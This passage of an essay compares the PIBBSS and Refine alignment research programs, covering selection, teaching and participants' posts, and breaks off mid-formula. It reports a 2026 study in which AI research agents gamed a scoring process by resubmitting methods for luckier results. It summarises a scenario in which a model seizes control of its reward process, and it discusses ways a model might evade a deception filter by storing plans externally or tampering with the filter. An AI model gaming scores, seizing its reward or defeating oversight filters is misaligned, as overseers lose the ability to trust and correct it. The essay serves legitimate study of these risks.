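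The disagreement is about whether existing theories all miss the same things. Suppose each theory misses 10% of what matters. If their gaps are unrelated, two theories together miss about 1% and three miss about 0.1%. But if they all miss the same 5%, combining them can't bring the gap below 5%, and closing it requires a new idea.

Leventov thought a shared gap very unlikely. Shimi's point about mentors is a reason to expect one, because people who learned from the same few researchers tend to overlook the same things. But this reason is not strong here, since Leventov's candidates included theories from outside the alignment community, such as those of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A more serious worry is that language models may think in ways quite unlike people. A SERI MATS director raised this in reply to Leventov and thought there was some chance that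 the field needed radically new methods.

Even a small gap could be dangerous if Shimi was right about closedness, because a very capable system might find and exploit whatever the theories left out. Leventov's objection is mainly about how a whole field should divide its effort, so it applies much less to an experiment with five people.

Mentors may also do more good than Shimi's argument allows. He accepted that mentorship had many benefits, but newcomers without a mentor still bring assumptions they learned elsewhere, including the belief that it is always possible to test something and try again. Shimi had complained in an earlier essay that well-meaning machine-learning researchers often produced work that did not help with alignment because they used their usual methods without checking whether they still applied. A mentor who knows the field can catch such mistakes early.

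There is also a risk that people who set out to be different will give up careful reasoning too soon. The reader who raised the point about garbage admitted having done this at times, and preferred to have many people think carefully about the problem and let variety follow from that.

A generalist mentor is supposed to avoid both problems, but giving useful feedback seems to require some view of what the problem is. Epistemological vigilance is such a view. It locates the danger in systems that pursue goals with great power, and a participant who learned alignment from Shimi would probably absorb that too. Shimi later had doubts of his own about aiming for radically new agendas.

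### When AI agents supply the ideas

In 2022 Shimi assumed that people would have to come up with new ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. It covered ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking. For each failure, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model.

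Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the score so that the others could build on it. The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark b, the researchers calculated

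closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

where the baseline is the model's score before training and the optimum is a perfect score. The result is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

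For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for the same benchmarks. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

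The comparison favoured the agents because the human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, and because the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues acknowledged both problems and did not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also noted that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas.

The follow-up experiments are more directly relevant to Refine. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help either. Across the ten failures, the agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model learn from non-sycophantic answers that it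 wrote itself.

This result counts against the idea that variety always helps, but all the agents had read the same published research, so they were already using many human ideas. In a test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the share of possible improvement achieved from 29.4% to 20.7%, though the researchers ran each version only once. When they accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the resulting methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

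The tasks also met several of the conditions that Shimi thought would not hold in alignment. The researchers had direct access to the models that misbehaved, and the agents could safely try 1,601 methods. Above all, somebody had already identified each failure and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues wrote that agents have nothing to improve on when a failure is unknown or has no benchmark. The work is also harder to check in such cases. Even on these tasks, which had clear scores, a monitor found the agents cheating on 39 of the methods, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier result.

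Ideas for fixing a well-defined failure are therefore much less scarce than they were when Shimi designed Refine. Conceptual researchers can still contribute by working out which failures to look for and what would count as fixing them. AI may take over some of that work too. As one next step, Chen and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the new failures of the next generation of systems from the failures of earlier ones.

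## Recruiting and selecting participants

PIBBSS and Refine both needed people who did not already think like alignment researchers. Such people are hard to reach because most have never heard of the field.

### Where the organisers advertised

Nora Ammann posted the PIBBSS call on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and asked readers to pass it on. The longer post that introduced the fellowship also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a version of the call circulated on at least one mailing list. Most of these places attract people who already care about AI risk, but the call was easy for outsiders to follow. It opened with a question about what biological and social systems can teach people about designing beneficial AI, and then named ten fields, including sociology. Four days before the original deadline, the organisers held an online question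 session, partly for people unsure whether to apply.

Shimi advertised Refine on websites and in chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, the community around LessWrong interested in reasoning well and, for many of its members, in the dangers of AI. His call would have been hard for outsiders to follow. To explain what he was looking for, he pointed to Wentworth, Christiano, Hubinger, Byrnes and Kosoy without saying who they were. He also used "babble", LessWrong slang for producing many ideas before judging them.

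### What they looked for

PIBBSS applicants needed research experience, a wish to help make AI safe, and a fit with one of the mentors' projects. The organisers preferred to judge individual projects on their promise rather than rank whole disciplines. One sample project was for a sociolinguist, who would study how new words and concepts spread through a society, what keeps a language stable meanwhile, and whether the answers would help people predict the effects of language models.

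In the July piece for Conjecture, Shimi ranked being "relentlessly resourceful" first among his criteria, access to strange and different ideas next, and understanding of the alignment problem last.

The phrase "relentlessly resourceful" comes from the investor Paul Graham, who used it to describe good startup founders. Founders meet new kinds of obstacles and cannot tell in advance how hard each one will be, so they have to keep trying different things rather than just persist. Shimi saw the same trait in the conceptual researchers he admired, who stayed with a question while they were still confused about it and did not hide their confusion by turning the question into mathematics too early.

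In a comment on the planned incubator, Adam Shimi explained the other two criteria. He wanted people who were excited about sources of evidence that alignment researchers had not fully used. Experience in alignment could help, but it could also bring the fixed assumptions he was trying to avoid. He could rank existing knowledge last because he planned to teach the basics at the start of the program.

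One reader of the call doubted Shimi would find enough such people. The reader thought high intelligence and the drive to become relentlessly resourceful are rare and mostly fixed early in life, and that people who have both are often busy with successful careers by the time they finish university. The reader suggested recruiting young people who were already doing remarkable things. Shimi was willing to consider exceptional applicants under 18 case by case.

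### How they tested applicants

PIBBSS had a fixed deadline and three rounds of selection.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 121 | |
| Invited to do a work task | About 60 | About half |
| Invited to an interview | About 40 | About two thirds |
| Accepted an offer | 20 | About half |

About one applicant in six became a fellow. The last row counts people who accepted an offer, so the organisers may have made more than 20.

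Refine had no fixed application deadline. Shimi reviewed applications as they arrived, planned to reply within about a week, and expected to decide within a month, with a work task in between. He wanted four or five people and took five. Neither the July piece nor *What I Learned Running Refine* gives the number of applicants, so an outsider cannot work out how selective the program was. This also makes the results harder to interpret, because results from five people chosen from 200 would be better evidence about the limits of the idea than results from five chosen from 15.

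Rolling admission makes it harder to select a varied cohort, because organisers have to decide on each application without knowing who will apply later. If they saw all the applications together, they could notice that the best six candidates were all philosophers and take only three of them. Refine's small size made this harder still, because with only five places each early acceptance filled a fifth of the cohort.

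### Who got in

The PIBBSS organisers gave approximate numbers for the fellows' backgrounds.

| Background | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Formal philosophy, philosophy of science | 5 |
| Physics, biophysics, complex systems, network theory | 4 |
| Neuroscience, computational cognitive science | 4 |
| Evolutionary biology, genomics, other biology | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

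Six of the 20 participants had almost no previous exposure to AI risk or alignment. Ten had heard of it but had not come across the technical discussions, and the other four had come across them.

Refine's participants knew the field much better than the PIBBSS fellows did. Only one of the five was fairly new to it, while roughly four fifths of the PIBBSS fellows were newcomers to technical work on alignment, though the two categories do not match exactly. Shimi wanted the more original ideas, but his cohort was closer to the existing field.

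Shimi's cohort was also unusual in having no British or American members. Four of the five came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Shimi had complained that people outside the United States had no program they could join in person, so Refine may have attracted them by offering one. But a mix of nationalities is weak evidence of a mix of ideas, because people in Prague and Berkeley who read the same websites will have met many of the same arguments.

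### The missing social scientists

In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi blamed his advertising first. The channels he used attracted applicants who were alike in many ways, and he wrote that there was no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist without seeking one out. He thought every training program he knew of had this problem, including PIBBSS, which had recruited a more varied group but struggled to attract social scientists.

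Before the fellowship, the PIBBSS organisers were unsure whether they could attract strong candidates from outside the usual fields, but the applications reassured them. They thought they had done very well with philosophy, physics and the brain sciences, and reasonably well with biology and computational social science. They thought they had done badly with legal and political theory, institutional economics, political economy and analytical sociology, and called this a missed opportunity. The cohort included two economists, but linguistics, legal theory and media studies, which the call had named, do not appear among the fellows' backgrounds.

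The organisers based this judgement on the people who applied, not on those they accepted, so a fairer or more imaginative selection process could not have fixed the shortage of legal and political theorists. A lack of suitable projects probably does not fully explain the shortage, since the announcement included the project for a sociolinguist.

This may be partly because some disciplines are much closer to alignment than others. Philosophers of science and complex-systems physicists already ask what a goal is, or how order arises from many simple parts, so they can recognise their own questions in the call for applications. Legal theorists need to be told why an AI researcher would want to know about law. Listing their field in the call doesn't explain this, and it is easier to explain in a conversation than in a forum post.

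Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the next PIBBSS fellowship, reported that most fellows again studied natural systems, although one was an assistant professor of law who worked on legal liability for harm done by AI. This was because they had had more success with people and communities in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. A program that recruits partly through its former fellows and their contacts will tend to keep finding similar people.

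### Research experience and other traits

At PIBBSS, fellows with little research experience tended to struggle more, and the organisers thought more structure would have helped them. The organisers still thought it was sometimes worth accepting a promising junior person, but they became slightly less likely to accept anyone without graduate-level research experience or the equivalent, and began looking for other ways to bring such people into the field.

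It is hard to know how much weight to give this finding, because the group was small and the organisers did not say how many fellows were inexperienced. Inexperienced fellows may have struggled because they knew too little about their own subject to bring anything useful from it, or because they did not know how to run a research project with little supervision. The remark about structure suggests the second reason, which a program could address by giving junior fellows more support instead of turning them away.

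Shimi's second criticism of his own selection was that he had not been strict enough about personal traits. He wrote that a program whose participants are to work independently as soon as it ends must push very hard for people who

- want to start on conceptual alignment as soon as possible,
- can cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research,
- can generate their own ideas, and
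- can make mistakes and change their minds.

Most of the five did well on these traits, but each had at least one that needed work. The list is more practical than the July criteria. His three ranked criteria did not include coping with insecure income and long stretches without recognition, though being relentlessly resourceful might cover some of it. He left unusual ideas off the list because he treated them as a matter for outreach.

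These two remedies conflict. A linguist who has never heard of alignment cannot already want to work on it as soon as possible. Most people who do want this have spent months or years reading about AI risk, and most of them did that reading on the websites where Shimi had advertised. If he had written to linguistics departments and then chosen only applicants with all four traits, he would probably have rejected nearly all the linguists.

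### Where variety comes from and where it is lost

Advertising limits how varied a cohort can be, because organisers can give unusual applicants a larger share of the places but cannot accept kinds of people who never applied.

PIBBSS's numbers give a rough idea of how many applicants it takes to get a particular field represented. If five of the 121 applicants had been legal theorists, each with the same chance of a place as everyone else, there would still have been about a 40% chance that none of them got in. For a 90% chance of at least one legal theorist among the 20 fellows, about 12 would have had to apply, a tenth of the whole pool. A call that merely names ten fields is therefore unlikely to bring in fellows from all ten, and an organiser who wants a particular field represented has to recruit heavily there or give its applicants priority.

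Applicants also selected themselves. Shimi ranked understanding of alignment last, but he noted in the July piece that anyone who cared enough to apply would normally have some. In practice, applicants needed some familiarity with the field, because the channels he chose filtered out people without it before he compared any candidates.

Selection then removes variety whenever organisers treat closeness to the field as a sign of quality. A reader of Shimi's retrospective had the impression that SERI MATS, which until then had recruited almost entirely from the effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety communities, strongly favoured people with previous work in AI safety or existing connections. The reader thought this was sensible for most programs, since past work and endorsements are useful evidence, but not for one designed to find unusual ideas. People endorsed by established researchers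 have often learned the subject from those same researchers.

Mentors can also narrow the pool of applicants. In a notice seeking PIBBSS fellows for a mathematical agenda, one mentor described the typical applicant as a PhD student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science and required experience of proving original theorems. This requirement is reasonable for the work, but it excludes most of the people PIBBSS set out to reach.

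After the first summer, the PIBBSS organisers planned to tighten selection. They wanted fellows on prosaic projects to have some exposure to machine learning, because those who had it made better progress. They also meant to be more careful about accepting people whose academic careers pulled them away from the fellowship's aims. Both changes address real problems, but they also make it harder for academics with no links to AI to get in.

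Later cohorts were more experienced, by about three years on average in 2023 and even more in 2024. That did not by itself broaden the range of work, and in *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* the organisers said they wanted a better balance of research directions in future. They have kept trying to recruit from a wider range of fields. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, the call for a 2026 program in Cape Town, invites political theorists, linguists and people from the humanities, and says applicants do not need a project in mind because the organisers will help them develop one during the interviews.

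Organisers can reduce the conflict between wide recruitment and strict selection by testing for research ability before the program starts and for interest in alignment some weeks later. A good linguist can show research ability beforehand, but may need weeks of reading and discussion to become interested in alignment. The first PIBBSS cohort gives some support for this approach, since its organisers found it easier than expected to introduce AI risk to people who knew little or nothing about it, including people from disciplines that had rarely been part of the discussion.

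## Teaching and mentoring

Most of the PIBBSS fellows were new to technical work on alignment, so the organisers began teaching them six weeks before the fellowship started. Refine's participants knew more, and Adam Shimi spent less time on introductory material. He wanted to teach them how to judge ideas, including ones that nobody had proposed yet.

### The PIBBSS reading group

The reading group introduced the main arguments about AI risk. Sahil Kulshrestha ran the sessions and suggested their format, "deep reading", in which nobody prepares beforehand. Members take turns reading the text aloud, mark passages as they go, and stop regularly to discuss them.

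*Why you should try a live reading session*, by someone who ran three such groups with friends, colleagues and a local LessWrong club, explains that missing the reading doesn't keep people away and that more of them speak because the text is fresh in everyone's mind. In a group that includes a chemist, an economist and a philosopher, anyone can also ask about jargon as soon as it comes up.

The drawback is that the format is slow. In those three groups, an article that takes 20 minutes to read alone took an hour and a half on average. If PIBBSS held one session of that length a week, in six weeks the fellows would have read together what one person could read alone in about two hours. The PIBBSS organisers were still very happy with the format.

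TJ developed the reading list with help from Ammann, Kulshrestha and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, and PIBBSS later opened a longer version to the public. Ammann and particlemania (2023), in *Announcing “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” (facilitated reading group)*, gave a theme for each week after an introductory one:

1. Why a machine might be able to pursue goals by reasoning about the consequences of its actions.
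2. Why it can be hard to point such a machine in a safe direction.
3. Instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things, such as resources.
4. The risks from systems that try to predict everything.
5. Why watching over AI systems may give an advantage to those that deceive.
6. Why many systems with no common goal can still push the world somewhere harmful together.

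The public version dropped the rule against homework. Members read on their own for at least two hours a week, then joined a 90-minute call in groups of four to eight with a facilitator. PIBBSS's *Announcing new round of “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” Reading Group* described plans for six more groups in the winter of 2023–24.

The reading list deliberately favoured no particular way of solving the problem. That suited fellows about to work on very different projects, but it meant they would have to learn about current methods elsewhere.

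### Retreats, speakers and check-ins

The retreat outside Oxford continued the introduction and added some mathematics. Its sessions fell into four groups.

| Subject | Some of the sessions |
|---|---|
| AI risk | Instrumental convergence; misalignment as systems theorists see it; security mindset |
| How alignment researchers can know things | Epistemological vigilance; drawing conclusions about future systems from present stand-ins; telling good analogies from bad ones |
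| Mathematical methods | Introductory lectures on information theory and on the theory of reinforcement learning; the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Research frontiers | How strongly different AI designs pursue goals; the PIBBSS research map |

Security mindset is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, even if it normally works. The natural abstraction hypothesis is John Wentworth's conjecture that very different minds will form many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because the world makes those concepts useful summaries. If it is true, what biologists learn about one kind of mind is more likely to hold for another, and PIBBSS was largely betting on this.

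The second retreat took place near Prague a few weeks before the end of the fellowship, next to a summer school on human-aligned AI. Fellows presented their research and asked for criticism. They also practised "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a specific claim on which both their views depend. One disagreement was over whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human thinking than in a living cell. At both retreats, informal discussions kept returning to a few questions, including how to tell a system that helps someone from one that manipulates them.

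Between the retreats, fellows had a weekly check-in, optional co-working sessions and a talk roughly every two weeks. Some speakers were alignment researchers, such as Alex Turner, who spoke on shard theory, the idea that training gives a system many drives that apply in different situations instead of a single goal. Speakers from outside the field included Simon DeDeo, on what makes a good explanation, and Michael Levin, on agency at several levels of a living body.

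A fellow's experience must have depended a great deal on the mentor and on where the fellow lived. The organisers gave some fellows more research help than others. The shared office in Prague was optional, so a fellow working from home might have met the rest of the group in person only at the retreats.

### Refine's opening weeks

When Shimi announced Refine in April 2022, he planned to spend the first month on what the alignment problem is and on the approaches people had already tried. Participants would work out the assumptions behind each approach and end up with a map of the field. They would then spend about two months coming up with research bets and testing them, and would finish with one worth pursuing for another six months.

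By July he had cut the teaching to two weeks and extended the work on ideas to ten. In the July piece for Conjecture, he moved most of the survey of existing approaches to a reading group before the program began, covering five posts by well-known researchers. Andrew Critch described how many AI systems, none of them in control, could together cause a disaster. Wentworth explained why he studied agent foundations. Evan Hubinger asked how anyone could become confident that a machine-learning system is safe, and Paul Christiano described how he does research. Nate Soares argued that an AI system's abilities might suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour did not.

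The first week was to cover the history and philosophy of science. Participants would read Shimi's own essays on productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance and research that develops through repeated rewriting, along with material on why a field needs several approaches. The second week was to cover the epistemology of alignment, meaning how researchers can know anything about AI systems that do not exist yet, through a map of conceptual alignment research and an idea Shimi called "unbounded atomic optimization".

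The participants seem to have moved on to their own ideas even sooner than this. They spent a week on reading, discussion and exercises before the first day set aside for writing blog posts, 12 August, and by 19 August they had finished a first week of research. Shimi later wrote that unbounded atomic optimization had taken up much of the discussion, so he probably taught some of the second week's material alongside that research.

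### Unbounded atomic optimization

Shimi published the idea a few days before the program began, in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022). He had noticed that alignment researchers disagree widely, yet the disasters they describe have much in common. In one well-known scenario, a single AI system improves itself so fast that nobody can react. In Critch's, the danger comes from how a whole automated economy works. Shimi wanted one description that covered all of these disasters, and the one he wrote has three parts.

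- **Optimization** means pushing the world towards a chosen set of states. This takes more effort if the set is small or far from how things are now, or if the result has to be very likely or has to last.
- **Unbounded** means finite but with no known limit. Kings and emperors were powerful, but Shimi pointed out that none of them managed to avoid death.
- **Atomic** means that nobody can interrupt it in practice. Shimi took the word from computing, where other programs can see an atomic operation only as not yet begun or already finished.

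He abbreviated this to UAO, pronounced "wow". He expected technology to keep increasing how much people and machines can change the world, and he gave three reasons why this would become harder to interrupt. Computers act faster than people, so human supervision slows them down and companies have a reason to remove it. Competition rewards developers who release impressive systems without understanding them, and those developers may not notice when to step in. Stopping might require a worldwide agreement, which is hard to reach when anyone who carries on gets the benefits.

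UAO does not lead to catastrophe by itself, because the outcome also depends on the goal. Shimi's example was an instruction to produce 20 billion paper clips a year in the United States, about twice current output. A moderately capable system could do this by building factories. If the instruction also required the target to be met with near certainty and for good, a far more powerful system would reach the target easily and could use its remaining effort only to make the result more secure. It might stop anyone who could close the factories, and eventually rearrange the planet to suit paper-clip production.

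Shimi treated goals of the form "as much as possible" separately. Let U(s) be the score that such a goal gives to a state of the world s. One of his conditions for catastrophe is that there is some threshold t for which

- the system can reach a state with U(s) ≥ t, and
- every state with U(s) ≥ t is terrible for people.

The other condition is that the outcomes people had in mind when they chose the goal score far below the maximum, so the system has no reason to stop at them. Someone who wants to avoid the catastrophe can look for a goal without such a threshold, or ask whether realistic goals have one.

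UAO let participants see existing agendas as different ways of filling in the same outline. Prosaic alignment assumes that neural networks will do the optimising, while Steve Byrnes assumes that algorithms like those in the human brain will. Participants could then look for a version that nobody was working on. UAO also gave them a way to check ideas from other fields. Economists study forces that reshape whole societies, but most of these forces act slowly enough for people to change course, just as cathedral builders could repair cracks that appeared over decades. Shimi thought economics could still be useful for alignment if people accounted for this difference when applying its results.

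The weakness of UAO, as Shimi acknowledged, is that it assumes the problem is hard. If AI systems become more powerful in small steps, with time to correct mistakes between them, the optimisation is not atomic and much of the argument no longer applies. Shimi thought this hope was mostly wishful thinking. A participant who disagreed would have had to argue against the main idea in the course. One reader liked the concept but objected to the name, saying that "atomic" only made people ask what it meant, and suggested "uninterruptible".

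Chin Ze Shen's experience suggests that some newcomers needed concrete pictures more than abstraction. Chin had read the standard books and taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, but realised at Refine that the central worry had never really felt real. Chin had been an engineer in the oil and gas industry, where people make a process safe by listing the ways it can fail and estimating how likely each one is. Seen that way, human extinction looked like one unlikely outcome among a huge number. UAO was meant for people who get stuck on particular scenarios, but it helped Chin to imagine the AI more concretely, as a person with immense power and its own aims, although introductions to the subject usually warn against thinking of AI in human terms.

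### Proposing, questioning and closing ideas

For the rest of the program, each participant was to repeat a cycle that Shimi had set out in July.

1. The participant comes up with an idea and explores it.
2. The participant and Shimi discuss what the idea assumes, what is interesting about it even if it fails, and where it breaks down.
3. They decide whether to close it or keep it open. They close it if it is irrelevant or not a priority, or if neither of them sees a way to improve or extend it.
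4. If the idea is closed, the participant writes something about it and starts again with a new one. If it is open, the next round takes up the questions that came out of the discussion.

Suppose a participant proposes having two AI systems check each other's work. Discussion shows that the proposal assumes the systems will not cooperate to fool their developers. If the participant sees a way to study when the systems would cooperate, that becomes the work of the next round. Otherwise, the participant writes up why the proposal fails and moves on.

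Writing up closed ideas fits Shimi's belief in productive mistakes, because other people can learn from a failure only if someone describes it. It should also make bad ideas easier to drop, since participants still have something to show for their work.

Shimi worried about how constant judgement would feel to the participants. He quoted a long passage from Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* about people who work for years without visible results and suffer most from the loss of respect. His compromise was to judge people when selecting them, judge the program once it was over, and only try to help in between. He admitted this was imperfect. Deciding to close someone's idea is also a kind of judgement, and the participants knew that established researchers would look at their work at the end.

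### Blog-post days

On certain days, everyone at Refine tried to finish and publish a post. Friends of the program and Shimi's colleagues on Conjecture's epistemology team joined in. LessWrong's *Refine* (2022), an index of posts connected with the program, lists work by four of the five participants from the weekend after the first of these days, and by two of them from the day after the second.

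Shimi did not mind the drop, and wrote in *Refine's Second Blog Post Day* that the participants who had not finished a post had done interesting research while trying to write one, or had read things that excited them. On a Monday in September, he announced that the third round would be that Friday, and some people used the whole week to write. One participant was trying out a role supporting other people's research and did not write anything.

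The third round was mainly meant to push participants to seek feedback. Shimi cared more then about how many ideas they produced and improved than about whether outsiders could follow the posts, and he left clear writing until October. This order makes sense for people who are still working out what they think, but it limits how useful the feedback can be, because readers can't say much about a post they don't understand.

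Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's October post *Refine: what helped me write more?* lists writing short notes instead of full posts, leaving drafts alone for a while, lowering his expectations, and knowing people who were keen to read his work. He noticed a big difference between Conjecture's office, where many people cared about alignment, and home, where nobody else did. This is one person's account, but it supports Shimi's decision to keep the group together in person.

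PIBBSS fellows had weekly check-ins but apparently no regular day for publishing. The organisers later concluded that they should have done more to get fellows to write up their progress sooner and more often. Many fellows were academics, who tend to save their results for a paper.

### Fourteen specialists or one generalist

PIBBSS mentors supervised projects close to their own interests, while Shimi gave feedback to all five Refine participants on whatever they chose to work on.

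A specialist can tell a fellow whether a result matters to a particular line of alignment research, and can often spot a mistake that a generalist would miss. PIBBSS also had 14 mentors, so a mentor with a poor sense of what mattered would have misled only one or two fellows.

Generalist mentoring was supposed to stop newcomers from adopting a supervisor's whole view of the problem. It freed them from any single established agenda, but it also gave one person a great deal of influence. If Shimi underrated a promising type of idea, this could have affected all five participants, and nobody else was regularly in a position to correct him. Participants commented on each other's drafts, and Conjecture's researchers were nearby. But the outside evaluators, among them Vanessa Kosoy and Ramana Kumar, were due to look at the work only at the end, when it was too late to change direction.

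Shimi also chose this arrangement because experienced conceptual researchers had little time to spare. If every participant in both programs had received one hour of mentoring a week, PIBBSS would have used 240 hours of its mentors' time over twelve weeks, or about six weeks of full-time work. Refine would have used 50 hours of Shimi's time over its ten weeks of idea work. The hours per participant would have been similar, but Refine took almost no time from researchers with agendas of their own.

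Ten of PIBBSS's 14 mentors answered its survey. Six said that the fellowship had been a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, two thought it was about equally good, and the other two presumably thought it was worse. The respondents said they had benefited mainly from developing their own thinking, meeting possible collaborators and making progress on joint research. They had volunteered to be mentors, so other researchers might be less satisfied.

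The organisers still saw mentors as scarce and considered running part of a future program without them. Fellows would have relied more on the organisers, each other and junior AI researchers, but the organisers expected this to be hard to do well.

Refine also faced a shortage of mentors, because a generalist mentor has to understand the alignment problem deeply and see value in almost any approach to it. Shimi thought researchers who studied the history of science and the epistemology of alignment would be a good fit. The small team he led at Conjecture did this kind of research, so any time it spent on mentoring would have come out of that work.

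Generalist mentoring also turned out to be less efficient than Shimi had hoped. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, he mentioned the "translation effort" of putting participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment. He thought he would have had to do much less of this if the participants had understood the problem in detail from the start.

### What the organisers thought they had failed to teach

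Shimi blamed part of this on his own teaching, in which he had mostly discussed UAO and epistemological vigilance and given feedback on ideas. He thought that all five participants understood alignment deeply by the end, but that a better structure would have got them there faster. He named three things he now considered necessary first steps.

He wished there had been explicit exercises, such as mapping out step by step how a piece of research was supposed to lead to safe AI. The first week had included some exercises, so he presumably wanted more or harder ones. He also wished that participants had started by finding as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment, and that they had been given a quick tour of the whole field as it stood.

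The April plan had included a very similar tour, but Shimi had dropped most of it to make more time for ideas. Chin filled some of the gap alone. In September, in the middle of the idea phase, Chin worked through the ML Safety Course, a series of video lectures by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and published a summary.

A tour of the field is risky for a program like Refine because participants may simply adopt one of the agendas they hear about. Looking for holes in each approach as they learn it might reduce that risk. It would also give them practice questioning their own ideas, which the cycle required from its first round.

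The PIBBSS organisers criticised themselves mainly for teaching too little machine learning. The mathematical lectures at the Oxford retreat covered information theory and reinforcement learning, but the organisers listed none on training neural networks or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. The gap mattered most for fellows on prosaic projects. For the next fellowship, the organisers planned to add teaching on machine-learning algorithms and interpretability. They also wanted to improve the existing lectures and give people on prosaic projects more research help.

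This would have been a lot to fit into twelve weeks when fellows also had projects to do. A biologist who has to learn machine learning first has less time for the biology that PIBBSS wanted. Teaching more machine learning in the weeks before the fellowship would reduce that conflict, but only for people who can spare the extra time.

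## What the Refine participants produced

Adam Shimi counted around 25 posts by Refine's five participants. The index on LessWrong lists 26, including one that Chin Ze Shen published in early November, just after the program ended. Readers' votes there give a rough idea of how well each person's work was received.

| Participant | Posts | Highest score | Most comments on one post |
|---|---|---|---|
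| Paul Bricman | 9 | 30 | 8 |
| Chin Ze Shen | 7 | 53 | 7 |
| Tamsin Leake | 6 | 63 | 10 |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | 3 | 53 | 8 |
| Linda Linsefors | 1 | 31 | 11 |

None of these posts was very popular compared with Shimi's announcement of Refine, which scored 144. Posts that are easy to read also tend to score higher. Chin's three-minute post admitting to having missed the point of alignment got 53 points, while Bricman's most technical post got 9.

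### Paul Bricman's search through analogies

Bricman planned to explore about a dozen themes that connected current machine learning with other subjects, and to keep those that led to productive mistakes. One theme treated AI models as ecologies adapting to a niche. In another, language models would grow competing belief systems, like cultures in a Petri dish. He put his notes on a branching website where visitors could question any step. Unlike a PIBBSS fellow, he had to cover both fields in each analogy himself, with Shimi's help.

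He also needed a way to compare his ideas. In *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios*, written at the end of the first week of research, he suggested using stories about AI disasters as tests. A proposal does well if it makes the disaster in the story less likely than minimal safety work would.

He tried this on a scenario by Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI. In it, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific work using a screen, mouse and keyboard. Alex learns to imitate people and then learns from human feedback on many tasks. It behaves well in the laboratory, so Magma connects it to the internet. Alex understands its own situation well enough to take control of the process that rewards it, and people can no longer intervene.

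Bricman tested two of his ideas against this story. One was "latent resonators", which are filters on a model's internal activity. Engineers would build each filter in three steps.

1. They give Alex varied problems that strongly tempt it to deceive people, and record what happens inside the model.
2. They look for the pattern that all the recordings share, which should be the deception.
3. They invert the pattern to get a filter that weakens it, and install the filter in the model.

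He then looked for ways Alex could get around the filter. Alex might learn a separate kind of deception for each topic, leaving no shared pattern to find. Engineers could then isolate and block each kind. Alex might store its deceptive plans in a document instead of its own memory, but it would have to reread them to act on them, and the filter could catch it then. Alex might also tamper with the filter itself. Bricman had only a weak answer to this, which was to use the same method to find and suppress the urge to tamper.

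His other idea, "deontic arrays", starts from a large written charter of moral principles and a copy in which every principle is negated. A model estimates whether the principles or their negations follow more naturally from what Alex has done, and Alex earns a reward when the principles do. To check the charter for gaps, engineers remove some principles and see whether the rest still prevent Alex from violating the ones removed.

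The charter's reward has to be combined with the reward from human feedback. Suppose people score an action at 100 and the charter scores it at 1. The ordinary average is 50.5, so an immoral action can still score well if it is popular enough. As one remedy, Bricman suggested the geometric mean, which is only 10 here. But that rule would also make it harder for people to overrule the charter when it was wrong.

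Bricman admitted that nobody can calculate a proposal's score on a story, because it depends on the judge's imagination and beliefs about AI, but he thought a noisy ranking would still help people notice promising ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how noisy such judgements are by having experienced researchers compare safety proposals in pairs, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The paper kept 92 pairs, using only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, and still estimated agreement at 77%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had no particular story to judge against, and having one might have helped them agree. Even so, a ranking like Bricman's could easily put two good proposals in the wrong order. The exercise seems more valuable for the objections it produced, and Bricman liked that it forced him to work out exactly how engineers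 would apply an idea.

### Representational tethers

In mid-September Bricman published a proposal for links, which he called representational tethers, that would make a model's internal representations easier for people to understand. These representations are the patterns of numbers in which the model encodes information.

The model needs a bottleneck, a narrow layer that all its information has to pass through. Call the pattern at that point z. During training, a translator T turns z into a human form, such as written text or a pattern of brain activity, and another translator B turns the result back. Developers add a penalty to the model's usual training, which in symbols is roughly

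penalty = a·‖z − B(T(z))‖² + b·D(T(z))

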